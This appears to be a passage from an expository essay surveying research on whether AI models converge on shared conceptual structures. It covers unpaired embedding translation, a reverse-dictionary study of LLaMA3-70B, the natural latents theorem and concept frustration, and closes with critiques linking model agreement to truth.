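If two models arrange things in the same way, we should be able to translate between their vectors without knowing which vectors correspond. Huh and colleagues suggested that convergence could make this possible. Jha and colleagues (2025) did it with cycle consistency, a method that learns one map from the first space to the second and another map back. A vector translated into the second space and back should return to where it started. Any reversible map can meet this condition, so methods of this kind also require the translated vectors to be distributed like real vectors in the second space.

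Success would be stronger evidence of shared structure than a high similarity score, because the translator has to find the correspondence without paired examples. Success depends on the structure having no symmetries. In the example with six words, the distances along Model A's line are the same from either end, so a translator could match "cat" with "bread" and still preserve every distance. Such mistakes are much less likely with thousands of words in hundreds of dimensions.

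Koepke and colleagues caution that results on unpaired translation and matching come from restricted settings and don't scale to real collections of pictures and text. One such study used image collections with 100 classes. Even a perfect translator between two models, like a program that aligns the vocabularies of two languages, would show only that the two share a structure.

### Comparing models' concepts with people's

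Models could agree with one another and still divide up the world differently from people. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a reverse dictionary task to look for a shared conceptual structure. They gave a language model example descriptions paired with words, then a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and asked for the word. Meta's LLaMA3-70B gave exactly the right word 79.5% of the time after one example and 89.5% after 24.

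When Xu and colleagues gave the model only one example, which paired the description in question with a random string, the model repeated the string. As they added correct examples for other concepts, the model increasingly gave the right word instead.

They then compared the similarities among the model's vectors for thousands of objects. With at least 24 examples, the choice of examples barely changed these similarities. Among 67 models, those that did well on the task had similar structures, while the weak ones differed from the strong ones and from each other. The closer a model's structure was to that of LLaMA3-70B, the better the model did on other tests of language and reasoning, with a correlation of 0.83.

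On a standard set of word pairs, the model's similarity scores had a correlation of 0.78 with human ratings, compared with 0.46 for fastText. In another test, people picked the odd one out of three pictured objects. The model agreed with them 52.4% of the time, compared with 43.5% for fastText and 33.3% for guessing.

These results look better than those of Shani and colleagues, who found little agreement between models and people about which birds are typical. But Xu and colleagues tested similarity between objects instead of closeness to a category, and they took vectors from full descriptions with examples, which gave the model far more context than a single word. The odd-one-out result is also less impressive than the correlation with word ratings, because FastText's fixed word vectors already score more than halfway between guessing and LLaMA3-70B.

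### When one agent's concepts determine another's

The studies so far report how much agreement there is, while Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when agreement is guaranteed. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. Alice wants to be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, meaning that anyone who knew the value of his could in principle work out hers.

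Suppose that X₁ and X₂ are photographs of two parts of the same bicycle. Both show its colour, but the scratches on one part have nothing to do with those on the other. Alice's hidden variable is the colour. It meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: given the variable Λ, the observations are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ). Once we know that the bicycle is red, one photograph tells us nothing more about the other.
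- *Redundancy*: each observation determines the variable on its own, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Either photograph shows that the bicycle is red.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. They prove that if Alice's variable is a natural latent, it is a function of *any* variable of Bob's that satisfies mediation. Bob's variable might be the paint recipe or the production batch, but it must determine the colour. Otherwise the photographs would still be correlated after we knew its value, and mediation would fail.

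The converse also holds. Bob can use X₁ as his variable, because once we know X₁, it gives us no further information about X₂. He can use X₂ for the same reason. If Alice's variable must be a function of whichever variable Bob chooses, then each photograph alone must determine it, as redundancy requires.

The theorem tolerates small errors. In Wentworth and Lorell's worked case, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same again. The bias satisfies mediation, because the two batches are independent once we know it. The majority side roughly satisfies redundancy, because both batches nearly always give the same answer. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the first. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the majority to within

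0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits

where 0 is the error in mediation. For comparison, not knowing the result of one fair coin toss is an uncertainty of 1 bit.

Temperature is a better example of a natural latent than the majority side, which doesn't satisfy mediation. In a gas at equilibrium, we can estimate the temperature from any reasonably large part, and distant parts are nearly independent given the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that many kinds of mind would come to use such variables, because a system that can pass on only limited information would favour variables that contain nothing superfluous. Their argument is informal, but it is a more precise version of the idea that compression produces concepts.

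The theorem's assumptions are demanding. Alice and Bob have to make the same predictions, divide the world into the same two observations and explain all of the dependence between those observations. Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. The theorem proves only that a translation exists, and the translation could be too complicated for anyone to find. It also doesn't determine what the variables refer to, since both conditions would still hold if we swapped "red" and "blue" throughout Alice's theory.

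### Concepts that don't fit together

Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, study cases where a machine uses a concept that people have left out. They imagine someone who believes the Earth is flat, navigates by distance to the North and South Poles, and expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. But on a round Earth, a traveller who goes deep underground can get closer to both poles at once. A model trained to locate things might use depth, and its reasoning would make no sense in the navigator's terms.

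Let r and l be two known concepts and j a hidden one. They are frustrated if

sign(link between r and l) ≠ sign(link between r and j × link between l and j)

In the example all three links are negative, so the product on the right is positive while the link between the two distances is negative. This isn't a logical contradiction, since three quantities can all be negatively correlated with one another, but it conflicts with what we would expect from the two known concepts alone.

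Parisini and colleagues looked for frustration in 28,000 news headlines, some of them sarcastic. Positive and negative sentiment tend to exclude each other, but both occur with strong sentiment. The researchers trained two small classifiers to detect sarcasm using vectors from the same language model. One used positive and negative sentiment, and the other also used the strength of the sentiment. Frustration between positive and negative sentiment was lower in the classifier that used all three concepts. A test with photographs of gulls and terns showed the same pattern.

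The evidence is modest. Each comparison used ten rounds of cross-validation, whose training sets overlap, and had a p-value of 0.0488, just below the usual cut-off of 0.05. The underlying language and image models didn't change, so the gain in consistency was in the classifier's version of the human concepts. The experiments suggest a way to notice that our list of concepts is incomplete, but they don't show that a model has an ontology we couldn't understand. In both cases, people already had the missing concept.

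### From agreement to truth

Huh and colleagues compare their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories come closer to the truth over time. Landau and Keren argue that similarity between models can't support such a conclusion. Their argument would apply even if future work found strong agreement between models, both local and global. Measures like CKA compare patterns of similarity among activations, so the disjunction problem arises for both models being compared. If we can't tell whether one model's state is about dogs or about pictures of dogs, finding the same state in a second model doesn't help. Landau and Keren think the evidence is compatible with the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

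Shared data could produce those structures even if they matched nothing in reality. Two models trained on books about Middle-earth would probably agree on where Mordor lies in relation to the Shire. Large language models learn from much of the same public text, including its myths, so their agreement is not fully independent evidence about the world.

The match between language and image models is harder to explain this way, because a camera doesn't copy what people write. Cats and dogs look alike, and people write about them in similar ways, and the obvious common cause is the animals themselves. People's choice of what to photograph can't explain why cats look more like dogs than like trucks. So the coarse agreement that survives the criticisms is some evidence that both kinds of model pick up real similarities. But it doesn't provide the account Landau and Keren ask for, of what the states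 do in each model and when they would count as wrong.

Researchers could test whether models agree because their training texts describe the same world, or only because those texts contain the same statements, by training two models on texts with different errors. Both collections of text would describe the same region, but each would usually misplace a few towns and villages, for example by putting a town on the wrong side of the river, and the two would misplace different ones. Both would also include enough reports of journeys to work out the true layout. If the models agreed with each other and with the true map more closely than either agreed with the usual statements in its own text, copying the text could not explain their agreement.
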